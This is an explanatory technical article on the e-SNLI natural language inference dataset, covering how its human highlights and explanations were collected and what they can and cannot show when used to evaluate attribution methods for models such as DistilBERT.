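# Testing explanation methods on natural language inference: the e-SNLI dataset and DistilBERT fine-tuning

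## Natural language inference and attribution scores

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is taken as given. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds. Researchers have long used the task to test whether a program handles the meaning of sentences. More recently, they have also used it to test methods meant to show which words mattered to a model. They compare the output of these methods with e-SNLI, a dataset that records which words people thought essential to each label.

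*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the labels with three pairs. In the contradiction pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The annotator explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. In the neutral pair, a child laughs in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." This may be true, but the woman could also be an aunt or a babysitter. The annotator wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." In the entailment pair, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". A man could lean over a truck without touching it, but entailment here means what an ordinary reader would conclude,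 which is a looser standard than logical proof.

### Building SNLI

The sentence pairs and their labels predate the explanations. They come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* and collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Nearly all the premises come from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Workers saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Because every prompt asked for one hypothesis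 per label, the three classes are almost equal in size, and a program that always gives the same answer is right only about a third of the time. About 2,500 workers contributed to the corpus, which contains 570,152 pairs.

Asking for captions of one photo also eased a problem in earlier datasets, where it was unclear whether two sentences described the same event. Suppose the premise says that a boat sank in the Pacific, and the hypothesis says that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. Always assuming a single event gives odd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch, as Bowman and colleagues point out. The assumption is natural for captions of one photo, because both describe the same scene.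 The stick pair depends on this assumption, since holding a stick contradicts being empty-handed only if both sentences describe the same adult.

Bowman and colleagues then asked four more workers to label each of 56,951 pairs, about a tenth of the corpus, including all the development and test pairs. Most training pairs have only their author's label. For the relabelled pairs, the author's label counted as the fifth vote, and a label with at least three votes became the gold label, the one treated as correct. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. The majority overruled the author on 6.8%, and about 2% had no majority. Leaving out the pairs with no majority explains the dataset sizes that later work reports, such as the 549,361 training, 9,842 development and 9,824 test pairs in Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates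 Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*.

### Attribution, plausibility, faithfulness and stability

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) a score for its contribution to the model's output. For an input with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the list of scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is called the attribution profile, and the k tokens with the highest scores are its top-k. The scores are always for a particular label, so "stick" might score well above zero for contradiction and below zero for entailment. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them this way, for a given model, input and class. For the stick pair, a contradiction profile might give 0.4 to "empty-handed", 0.3 to "stick", 0.2 to "holds" and close to zero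 to every other token, which would make those three words its top-3.

Whether that explanation is good depends on its purpose. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" to mean how convincing people find an explanation. In work on e-SNLI, it usually means overlap with a highlight, the set of input words that a human annotator marked as essential to the label. The highlight for the stick pair is "holds a stick" in the premise and "empty-handed" in the hypothesis, so the imagined top-3 recovers three of its four words.

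Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Stability is how similar the explanations of one input stay when someone retrains the model with another seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. In the experiments of Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, the seed set the order of the training data, the neurons that dropout switched off and the starting weights of the final classification layer. One might expect such details to wash out. They often do wash out of the predictions, but Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found that two copies of a classifier with different starting weights could agree on the vast majority of labels and still differ in which tokens received the highest scores.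 (Usage varies. Some authors call this property consistency, and keep "stability" for the case where one model receives two similar inputs.)

These properties can easily occur separately, as the stick pair shows. Suppose that one fine-tuned model, run A, never uses the premise. It answers "contradiction" because "empty-handed" appeared mostly in contradictions during training. This is a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the label without the reasoning the task is meant to require. Suppose that run B, trained from a different seed, gives the same answer by comparing "holds a stick" with "empty-handed".

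An explanation that marks all four highlighted words is then plausible for both runs but faithful only to run B. For run A, the faithful explanation is "empty-handed" alone, which a reader may find unconvincing because the word contradicts nothing unless one knows about the stick. A method that reported each run correctly would give different explanations for the two runs, so it would be faithful but unstable. Perfect stability is easy to achieve without using the model. A procedure that marks the longest word of each sentence returns "dressed" and "empty-handed" for every run.

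Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to define precisely. Jacovi and Goldberg tie it to the model's true reasoning process, which nobody can observe directly, and they argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) work with the model's behaviour on a particular input, which can be observed by changing the input and recording the output. They prove that three established measures can still disagree. For each pair of measures, there are two explanations of the same output that the measures rank in opposite orders. They attribute this to the general definition of faithfulness rather than to measurement error, because the definition does not specify what an explanation claims about the model or which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and each measure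 specifies these differently. Saying that one explanation method is more faithful than another therefore requires naming the measure.

### Why this task became a test bed

Kumar and Talukdar (2020) say they chose NLI for *NILE*, their study of models that write explanations, because the task is important and a large dataset with explanations already existed. These are probably the main reasons for using NLI, but the data also have properties that suit attribution methods in particular.

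e-SNLI inputs are short. Atanasova and colleagues count an average of 27.4 tokens per test input, compared with 834.9 per film review in another dataset with highlights. Kamp and colleagues, who count differently, report 21 tokens per pair, of which annotators highlighted about four. A person can therefore take in the attribution scores for a whole input at a glance. Short inputs also reduce the computation needed for methods that alter the text and rerun the model, though it can still be substantial. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, needed more than 1,000 model calls per input for its full analysis, so it limited that part to 100 inputs, 60 of them e-SNLI pairs. The audit left out HANS, an NLI test set designed to expose models that rely on word overlap, because HANS has no word-level highlights.

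e-SNLI also has plenty of training data. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets with human explanations. Among those with highlights, e-SNLI is the largest, with about 569,000 labelled pairs. FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, is second with about 136,000, and many of the others have a few thousand or fewer. A researcher can therefore fine-tune a small model to good accuracy with ten different seeds, without worrying that a shortage of examples caused the differences between runs.

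In natural language inference, the label depends on the relation between two texts, so a model that does the task properly has to use both. A single word such as "gorgeous" can reveal the label of a film review, but the effect of "empty-handed" in a hypothesis depends on the premise. It contradicts a premise in which an adult holds a stick, follows from one in which the adult carries nothing, and is neutral if the premise says only that an adult is crossing a road. This gives researchers a rough expectation for the attribution scores. If every high score on a contradiction pair is in the hypothesis, either the model took a shortcut or the explanation method missed the premise's influence.

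Each development and test pair has highlights from three annotators, while each training pair has them from one. Kamp and colleagues use the three sets to grade words by the share of annotators who chose them (none, a third, two thirds or all), and they note that such data are scarce elsewhere. For *ERASER*, a benchmark that combines seven datasets with highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured human agreement on 9,807 e-SNLI items, compared with 24 to 199 items for each of the other datasets where they measured it. Agreement on e-SNLI was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.743, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure is somewhat high because it compares each annotator with a majority that includes the annotator's own vote. It still gives researchers an idea of how much people differ from each other, which they can consider when a method's results differ from human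 highlights.

### What the highlights explain

The idea of testing attribution methods against these highlights comes from Camburu and colleagues, who created the dataset. They mainly wanted the written explanations, and asked for highlights first to guide the writing. But in their conclusion they propose using the highlighted words to train and evaluate attention models and "post-hoc explanation models", methods that pick out part of the input to explain a model after it has been trained.

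The difficulty with this proposal, and with all later uses of e-SNLI, is that the annotators explained the label without reference to any model. They saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and marked the words that made the label correct. They had not chosen the label themselves, and Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an annotator who doubts an assigned label may do little better than guess at the reason for it.

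The highlight on the stick pair is the same for runs A and B because it was fixed before either existed. A method that reproduces it exactly gets a perfect score on both runs, even though it is wrong about run A. The mismatch is clearer when the model's prediction is incorrect. The DistilBERT model that Kamp and colleagues study, a small language model fine-tuned on this task, has an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.89, so it mislabels roughly one pair in ten. On those pairs, the highlight marks reasons for an answer that the model did not give. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither gold labels nor human judgements of quality. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need the explanations.

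Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether agreement with people is a fair, if imperfect, stand-in for faithfulness, as it might be if accurate models learn to use the words that people use. On e-SNLI, the correlation between agreement and faithfulness was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three language models they tested. They measured agreement as the overlap between the human highlight and the top fifth of the tokens in each profile. For faithfulness, they kept those tokens, altered the rest, and counted how often the model's original answer survived better than it did with random sets of tokens of the same size.

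With about 400 pairs per model, the test would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, but it could have missed a weaker one. A noisy measure of faithfulness would also hide a real correlation, and this measure is sensitive to its settings. For one model on e-SNLI, the result changed by more than 40 percentage points when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the remaining tokens instead of deleting them. Still, no correlation has been found so far, and anyone who wants to use highlights as a proxy for faithfulness now has to show one.

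Agreement with people still has a more modest use. Atanasova and colleagues include it among their tests on the assumption that users will follow an explanation more easily if it resembles human reasoning, though they say that such an explanation need not explain the prediction. An explanation that is easy to follow can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

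## How e-SNLI's human explanations were collected

Camburu and colleagues collected the explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Bowman and colleagues had gathered the SNLI pairs three years earlier. They wanted each explanation to say why the relation between the two sentences was entailment, neutrality or contradiction. Each worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, clicked on the words they considered essential to that label, and then wrote a reason using those words.

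The quality of free text from thousands of workers is difficult to control, so Camburu and colleagues tried to block bad answers before workers could submit them. Workers highlighted words before writing, which gave them material for the explanation and let the web page check the explanation against the highlighted words. The explanation had to contain at least half of those words, spelled exactly as highlighted. Requiring all of them might have produced ungrammatical sentences, since a worker who had highlighted "holds" might need to write "holding". Workers also had to use some words they had not highlighted, because a proper explanation has to connect the keywords. The page also rejected explanations with fewer than three tokens and copies of the premise or hypothesis.

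The explanation for the stick pair, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", easily passes the checks because it reuses all four highlighted words and adds a link between them. "Holds a stick is purple empty-handed" would also pass, so although the checks could catch carelessness, they couldn't catch bad reasoning.

Camburu and colleagues also asked workers to focus on the less obvious elements and skip parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats word for word. Each explanation had to make sense on its own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women." For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise. For neutral and contradictory pairs, they were encouraged to list all the reasons, but one was enough.

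Because of these instructions, an unmarked word may still be relevant to the label. The stick pair is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same adult, but the instructions discouraged workers from highlighting "adult" because it appears in both. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, expect e-SNLI highlights to include all the relevant words, and DeYoung and colleagues also list them as more or less complete. That seems to overstate how complete the highlights are for neutral and contradictory pairs, where one good reason was enough.

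### The highlighting rule for each label

The page enforced a different highlighting rule for each label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for an entailment pair, and at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction pair. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

One of Carton and colleagues' examples shows how few words annotators had to mark under the contradiction rule. In the premise, a man "sits" on a couch with a pencil in his hand, and in the hypothesis he is "laying" down on the couch. The annotator marked only "sits" and "laying".

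Camburu and colleagues used the neutral rule to emphasise that the relation is asymmetric and to prevent workers from confusing the premise with the hypothesis. They also believed that the rules as a whole put workers in the right frame of mind, and the rules helped them filter out incorrect explanations. These reasons concern managing a large paid workforce and do not imply that the premise is irrelevant to a neutral label. The explanation for the swing pair relies on "child" and "woman", which the annotator could not highlight because they are premise words. An unmarked premise on a neutral pair therefore results from the interface, which complicates the scoring of attribution methods on those pairs.

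The rules probably also help explain why people marked much more text in some classes than in others. Carton and colleagues found that highlights cover close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs. The average over the whole dataset is 25.2%, and the three classes are almost equal in size, so the figure for contradiction should be near 20%.

### Errors in the written explanations

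To measure quality, Camburu and colleagues hand-graded the written explanations for a random sample of 1,000 examples, from 0 for incorrect to 1 for correct. If a pair required n arguments and the worker gave k of them, the score was k/n.

Camburu and colleagues gave no credit for template answers, which put both sentences into a stock phrase. A typical template was "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs and "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment. Such answers could pass all the browser checks because they are long, differ from either sentence alone and repeat every highlighted word. The researchers therefore made a list of templates and searched the entire dataset for explanations with an edit distance of less than 10 from one of them, meaning that fewer than ten small changes would produce the template. They collected new explanations to replace the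 matches, which made up 11% of the total.

The final error rate was 9.62%. By label, it was 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. (These figures do not quite fit together. With equal classes, the three rates would average about 12%, so either the sample contained unusually few entailment pairs or one of the numbers is off.)

One of the two reasons Camburu and colleagues give for the poor result on entailment is that workers had an incentive to write as little as possible, so they often mentioned one argument where the pair needed several. For example, one premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture. Camburu and colleagues count three arguments for that entailment, so an explanation that only pointed out that young men are people would score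 0.33. A contradiction pair needed only one argument for full marks, so part of the gap between the labels comes from the stricter standard for entailment.

The other reason is that many entailed hypotheses are almost a subset of the premise, which leaves little to explain. If a woman "is riding a bike" and the hypothesis is "A woman on a bike", it is hard for an annotator to do more than repeat the hypothesis. One wrote, "Woman riding a bike means she is on a bike".

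All these rates describe the written explanations. Attribution studies mostly use the highlighted words, which this grading did not cover. A worker could highlight sensible words and then write a lazy explanation, so a 19.55% error rate for entailment explanations does not mean that a fifth of entailment highlights are bad.

### What an attribution study receives

6,325 workers provided about 608,000 explanations, counting three for each development and test pair. That is about 96 per worker, or slightly more if the replaced explanations are included. Camburu and colleagues report an average of 860, which would require more than five million explanations. With either average, many pairs share an annotator, and a worker's habits may recur across them.

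Split sizes vary slightly between papers. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for development and testing, including the pairs with no majority label. The *Dataset Card for "esnli"* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, lists 549,367 training pairs. Kamp and colleagues removed six pairs with no hypothesis for their 2023 study, which explains their smaller figure. DeYoung and colleagues have 549,309 training pairs, with 9,823 and 9,807 in the smaller splits. These differences are too small to affect a result. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) lists 9,842 pairs in the test split, but that is the size of the development split, so either the number or the name is probably a mistake.

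The version on Hugging Face has fields for up to three written explanations but none for highlights, so researchers who need the highlights have to use the original files. There, Camburu and colleagues put stars around each highlighted word. They tell users to read the highlights from these marked sentences and ignore another set of fields whose name also suggests highlights. Workers had to click each word individually, which took four clicks for the stick pair, so a highlight can have gaps.

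Punctuation stayed attached to the neighbouring word, so workers could not select a comma or full stop separately. Clicking on "stick" at the end of the premise, for example, also selected the full stop. Because attribution methods score punctuation marks, a researcher has to decide what human value to give each mark. Kamp and colleagues set it to 0.

Their average of four highlighted tokens per pair has a spread of 3, so some pairs have one highlighted word and others have seven or more. DeYoung and colleagues' figures agree with this average. Their training data contain 1,199,035 separate highlighted stretches averaging 1.8 tokens each, or about 2.2 stretches and 3.9 tokens per pair. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports that highlights cover about 21% of input tokens.

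Kamp and colleagues graded each word in a test pair by the share of the three annotators who marked it, so a grade is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If all three annotators had marked "empty-handed" in the stick pair, two had marked "stick" and one had marked "holds", these words would get 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Ties are common because there are only four possible grades. When they needed to rank the words, they broke ties at random, and they acknowledge that this adds some variability to their results.

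### Why papers report different lengths

e-SNLI papers give different figures for the length of the input and the size of the highlight. *What to Learn, and How* (2021), a study of training models on human highlights, reports 6.1 highlighted tokens per training example, about 50% more than Kamp and colleagues do. The table compares the main counts.

| Source | What it counts | Mean length | Highlighted |
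|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | Words, split at spaces | 21.3 | 5.0 (25.2%) |
| Kamp and colleagues (2023) | Tokens per pair | 21 | 4 |
| Kamp and colleagues (2024) | Tokens per pair | 24.4 | 4 |
| Kamp and colleagues (2025) | Share of tokens | – | 21% |
| *What to Learn, and How* | Tokens, training set | 23.5 | 6.1 |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Tokens from the spaCy software | 16.0 | 27.3% (training) |

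Most of the variation comes from how a token is defined. The stick pair has 14 words if it is split at spaces, and 19 tokens if punctuation marks, including the hyphen in "empty-handed", are counted separately. The input to a model such as DistilBERT also includes a marker at the start and a separator after each sentence, which brings the total to 22. The model's tokenizer would also split any rare word into pieces. The highlight gets longer too, because "empty-handed" is one word but three tokens.

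The longest input has 113 tokens in Kamp and colleagues' 2023 paper and 73 in their 2024 paper, so the two figures probably come from different splits of the dataset. Carton and colleagues report that 25.2% of words are highlighted, but dividing their 5.0 highlighted words by 21.3 gives 23%. The two percentages can both be right if 25.2% is the average of each pair's own percentage, which gives a short, heavily highlighted pair as much weight as a long one.

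The figure of 16 from DeYoung and colleagues needs a different explanation. They store the premise and the hypothesis as separate documents and describe 16 as the average length of a document. But Bowman and colleagues found that premises average 14.1 tokens and hypotheses 8.3, so the average for single sentences should be about 11. A better clue is that the benchmark has 944,565 documents for 568,939 pairs, or 1.66 per pair. That is roughly what one would expect if neutral pairs, whose premises nobody could highlight, contributed only their hypotheses. The average text per pair would then be 17 or 18 tokens by Bowman and colleagues' count, which is close to 16. It would also help explain why DeYoung and colleagues report a higher highlighted share than the others. (The same method of counting is why their overview table lists 911,938 training items, although the training set has only 549,309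 pairs.)

These counts are all correct, but a researcher who sets k to match human highlights will get a different k from each. Researchers studying a model's attributions should therefore count highlighted tokens with that model's tokeniser.

### Different reasons for the same label

The annotators did not choose the label, so they could disagree only about the reason for it, and their explanations often differed. Camburu and colleagues compared the third explanation for each example with the other two using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, and the score was only 22.51. The low score could reflect differences in wording, since people can express the same reason in many ways.

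*LiTEx* (Hong et al., 2025) sorts written explanations into eight categories. Six cover reasons based on the text, such as word meaning, sentence structure, logical conflict, or information missing from the premise. The other two cover reasons based on world knowledge, either simple facts or inferences about how people and things normally behave. One annotator categorized the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, each explained by three annotators. The explanations fell into more than one category for 61.2% of the pairs.

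Explanations varied the most for entailment pairs. All the explanations for a pair belonged to one category in only 22.0% of entailment pairs, compared with 43.0% of contradiction pairs and 52.3% of neutral pairs. Annotators can show that a hypothesis follows from the premise in many ways, but they usually explain a neutral label by saying that the premise does not establish the hypothesis.

The 61.2% probably overstates how often people had truly different reasons. In one entailment pair, a person works with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near a pile of coconuts. One explanation, that being with the pile implies being near it, was categorised as word meaning. Another, that a person who is with the pile on the ground is near it, was categorised as an inference from world knowledge. Most readers would call these the same reason. The scheme is fairly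 reliable, as two people who categorised 201 other explanations reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.862. But they could agree on how to separate two categories even when the difference matters little to the argument.

Other cases are clearer, and they show that annotators can mark the same words for different reasons. In one pair, two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that people do not wear tank tops in Alaska. Annotators also sometimes mark different words to make essentially the same point. The overlap between two annotators' highlights is therefore an imperfect guide to whether they reasoned alike.

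Hong and colleagues also tested how far the written explanation determines which words people highlight. Two annotators received 201 items with the label and a written explanation, and marked the words that supported it. The researchers measured agreement by intersection over union, the number of words both people marked divided by the number at least one marked. Agreement was 0.889 between the two annotators, but only 0.659 and 0.712 between each of them and the original e-SNLI highlights.

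For comparison, DeYoung and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.799 between each original annotator and the majority, or an intersection over union of about 0.67. The original annotators did not see each other's reasons, so much of their disagreement seems to have come from having different reasons in mind. The comparison is loose, however, because the two new annotators may have had more similar habits than a crowd of thousands. They may also have marked premise words on neutral pairs, which the original workers could not do, and that alone would reduce their overlap with e-SNLI.

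Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether the form of the sentences in a pair predicts disagreement over its label, using pairs from SNLI and a similar corpus, each labelled by 100 people. Features such as negation and quantifiers explained only a few percent of the variation between pairs. These features also had no detectable link to the kinds of disagreement, including differences in LiTEx categories. All the pairs came from a low-agreement collection, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) extends the LiTEx categories to two datasets where annotators also disagree about the label, to examine which reasons accompany which labels. So far, there is no easy way to filter e-SNLI for pairs with only one good reason.

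This makes it risky to treat any one highlight as the correct answer. In the swing pair, one annotator might mark "mother", another "daughter" and a third "playing", since the premise mentions no game. Each word is a sufficient reason for the neutral label, and Camburu and colleagues would score each highlight as fully correct. If this were a training pair, the dataset would contain only one of the three highlights, and an attribution profile that picked out either of the other words would look wrong. On a test pair, averaging the highlights would give each word 0.33, which looks like weak evidence even though any one of the words is enough to make the pair neutral.

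A researcher can avoid some of this by comparing the profile with each annotator's highlight separately. Kamp and colleagues (2024) recommend that future datasets also record which annotator worked on which item. Researchers could then tell whether a word scored 0.33 because of one person's habits or because the pair has several good explanations.

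## What the three labels let an explanation show

The labels differed in their highlighting rules, but they also differ in the evidence they need. Entailment requires the premise to support everything in the hypothesis, contradiction requires only one conflict between the two, and neutrality depends on the premise leaving something in the hypothesis unsupported. These differences limit what any explanation can show, whether it comes from a person or an attribution method.

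### The evidence each label needs

In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split each hypothesis into its smallest separate claims and compare every claim with the premise. Under their rules, a premise entails a hypothesis only if it entails every claim, and contradicts the hypothesis if it contradicts at least one claim. The pair is neutral if the premise contradicts none of the claims but does not entail all of them.

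In one contradiction pair, the premise has a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The premise contradicts two parts of the hypothesis, that both people are men and that they are working by hand. Either contradiction is enough for the label, so an explanation that marks "daughter" and "men" is as good as one that marks "lawn mower" and "by hand", even though the two explanations share no words.

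In one neutral pair, the premise describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee." The premise leaves open whether the men are brothers and why they are climbing. Either open claim is enough to make the pair neutral, so an explanation needs to mention only one. An explanation of entailment, however, has to cover every claim in the hypothesis, which is probably one reason annotators marked so many more words on entailment pairs.

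How much an entailment explanation has to cover depends on how finely one divides the hypothesis. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) uses the same three rules, but its software finds only one fact in 89.2% of SNLI test hypotheses. Srikanth and Rudinger get six claims from "two men cut grass by hand". The rules also have exceptions, because claims that are neutral separately can contradict the premise together. If the premise is that only one person is in a park, that person could be a man sitting or a woman standing, so each claim is neutral, but a hypothesis that makes both claims contradicts the premise.

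A model can also give the right label without finding the part that justifies it. Srikanth and Rudinger asked six large language models, the newest from 2024, to label whole pairs and then the separate claims. Depending on the model, the claim labels were inconsistent with the pair label on 12% to 26% of pairs. GPT-4o was inconsistent on 21% of the pairs it labeled contradictions and 7% of those it labeled neutral, though the pattern differed for other models. Some of these failures may come from awkwardly worded claims. But when a model labels a pair a contradiction and none of its claims contradicted, it is unclear what a faithful explanation should mark.

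In *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022), Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues built similar rules into a model. The model compares the premise with one stretch of the hypothesis at a time, flags stretches that contradict the premise or lack support from it, and derives the label from the flags. In one pair, the premise describes a man in a wetsuit leaving the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is "carrying a surfboard". The model flags only those three words and returns "neutral". Its accuracy on SNLI was 90.33%, slightly below the 90.77% of an ordinary model of the same type.

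Stacey and colleagues also checked the model against e-SNLI highlights that form one unbroken stretch of the hypothesis. When a span of the hypothesis contained the whole highlight, the model gave that span the pair's correct label 84.75% of the time, without training on highlights. This test is fairly lenient because it includes long spans, and labeling a span that covers most of the hypothesis is almost the original task.

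This model predicts entailment when there are no flags, so it has no flags to explain that prediction. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes a system that labels spans of the premise instead and defaults to neutral. It predicts entailment or contradiction only if it finds a span that supports or contradicts the hypothesis. For a neutral pair, an explanation can therefore mark the unsupported claim in the hypothesis, but there is no corresponding evidence to mark in the premise.

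### Counting matches on a neutral pair

A neutral label still depends on the content of the premise. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) reprint a neutral e-SNLI pair in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* with the premise "An old man with a package poses in front of an advertisement" and the hypothesis "A man poses in front of an ad for beer." The annotator explained that not all advertisements are for beer. Changing "advertisement" in the premise to "beer advertisement" would make the label entailment, and changing it to "shoe advertisement" would probably make it contradiction. A model must check what kind of advertisement the premise describes to handle this pair properly, so a faithful attribution method may well give "advertisement" a high score.

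The annotation rule for neutral pairs kept "advertisement" out of the highlight. The task's logic implies only that no premise word establishes the extra claim.

This puts a ceiling on agreement. Suppose that the highlight is "ad for beer", and that a method's top-4 is "man" and "advertisement" from the premise and "ad" and "beer" from the hypothesis. Only the last two can match. Two of the method's four words are correct, for a precision of 50%, and it finds two of the three highlighted words, for a recall of 67%. The F1 score is 0.57. With all four words in the hypothesis, the method could have matched the whole highlight and reached 0.86. In general, if a method puts $p$ of its top $k$ words in the premise and the highlight has $h$ words, then

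$$\text{matches} \le \min(k - p,\ h).$$

This formula does not measure how faithful the method is. If the model did rely on "advertisement", a method that correctly reports this loses a match. Two premise words out of four is also an ordinary result, because SNLI premises are longer than hypotheses and a random ranking would put about 2.5 of its top four tokens in the premise.

The choice of $k$ also affects the labels differently. Kamp and colleagues fix $k$ at four to match the average number of highlighted words. But by the percentages Carton and colleagues report for each label, a 21-word pair would have about three highlighted words if it is neutral and eight if it is an entailment. The top four words would then include at least one unhighlighted word for a typical neutral pair, and at most half of the highlighted words for a typical entailment pair.

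A researcher can remove the ceiling on agreement for neutral pairs by ranking only their hypothesis words. But the score then doesn't reflect whether the model used the premise, which is one of the main things an explanation of an NLI model should reveal. Reporting agreement separately for each label is safer because it at least keeps the neutral ceiling from lowering an overall average.

### Direction and pairing

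Camburu and colleagues identify another limitation of any explanation made only of words from the input. If a method extracts "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", these words do not show whether the model learned that a woman is a person or, wrongly, that a person is a woman. They also do not show whether the model matched "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors".

"A woman is on a mountain" entails "A person is outdoors". If the sentences swap places, the label is neutral, because the person outdoors could be a man on a beach. A model that had only learned that "woman", "mountain", "person" and "outdoors" often occur together might answer "entailment" both times, with those four words at the top of both attribution profiles. Its answer would be correct on the original pair, and its explanation would look ideal.

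An attribution profile shows which sentence each word came from. This can make the explanation seem more informative than it is, because a reader who sees "woman" in the premise and "person" in the hypothesis naturally supplies the correct inference. Some pairs in HANS, the test set for models that rely on word overlap, are harder still. Stacey and colleagues cite the premise "the doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "the doctor paid the actor", where the important words are the same and the label depends on who paid whom. A method that scored pairs of tokens could show which words the model had matched, but not the direction of the inference.

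A written explanation can express both the pair of words and the direction of the relation between them, as in "A woman is a person." It can also express that something is missing. "Not all advertisements are ad for beer" describes the gap between the sentences, while a highlight can only mark the words that go beyond the premise.

A written explanation may not determine the label. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Even so, a classifier they trained on the explanations alone chose the right label for 96.83% of test pairs. Some of that accuracy probably comes from stock phrases rather than reasoning, since "doesn't mean" is typical of neutral explanations and "cannot" of contradictions.

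### Shortcuts in the hypotheses

Many real models behave like Run A, the imagined model that answers "contradiction" because of the word "empty-handed". For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Two other types of classifier did about as well.

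This is possible because the workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits. The table lists some of the words that Gururangan and colleagues found most closely associated with each label, and the habits that probably produced them.

| Label | Typical words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument, at least | Replacing a detail with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favourite, because | Adding a plausible detail or motive |
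| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Denying the premise or changing the activity |

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words in the table, and their sample neutral caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

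A single word in the hypothesis can be a very reliable clue to the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) counted words in about a quarter of the SNLI training pairs and found that the label was contradiction for 84% of hypotheses containing "sleeping" and 93% of those containing "Nobody". But most hypotheses contain none of the strongest clues, so a classifier needs many weaker ones to reach 67%.

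These words are sometimes good evidence. "Sleeping" contradicts a premise in which somebody is running, and "animal" correctly describes a dog in the premise. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the individual examples are correct and that the problem is how often certain words appear with certain labels. "Sleeping" could therefore get a high attribution score whether the model compared it with "running" or never used the premise.

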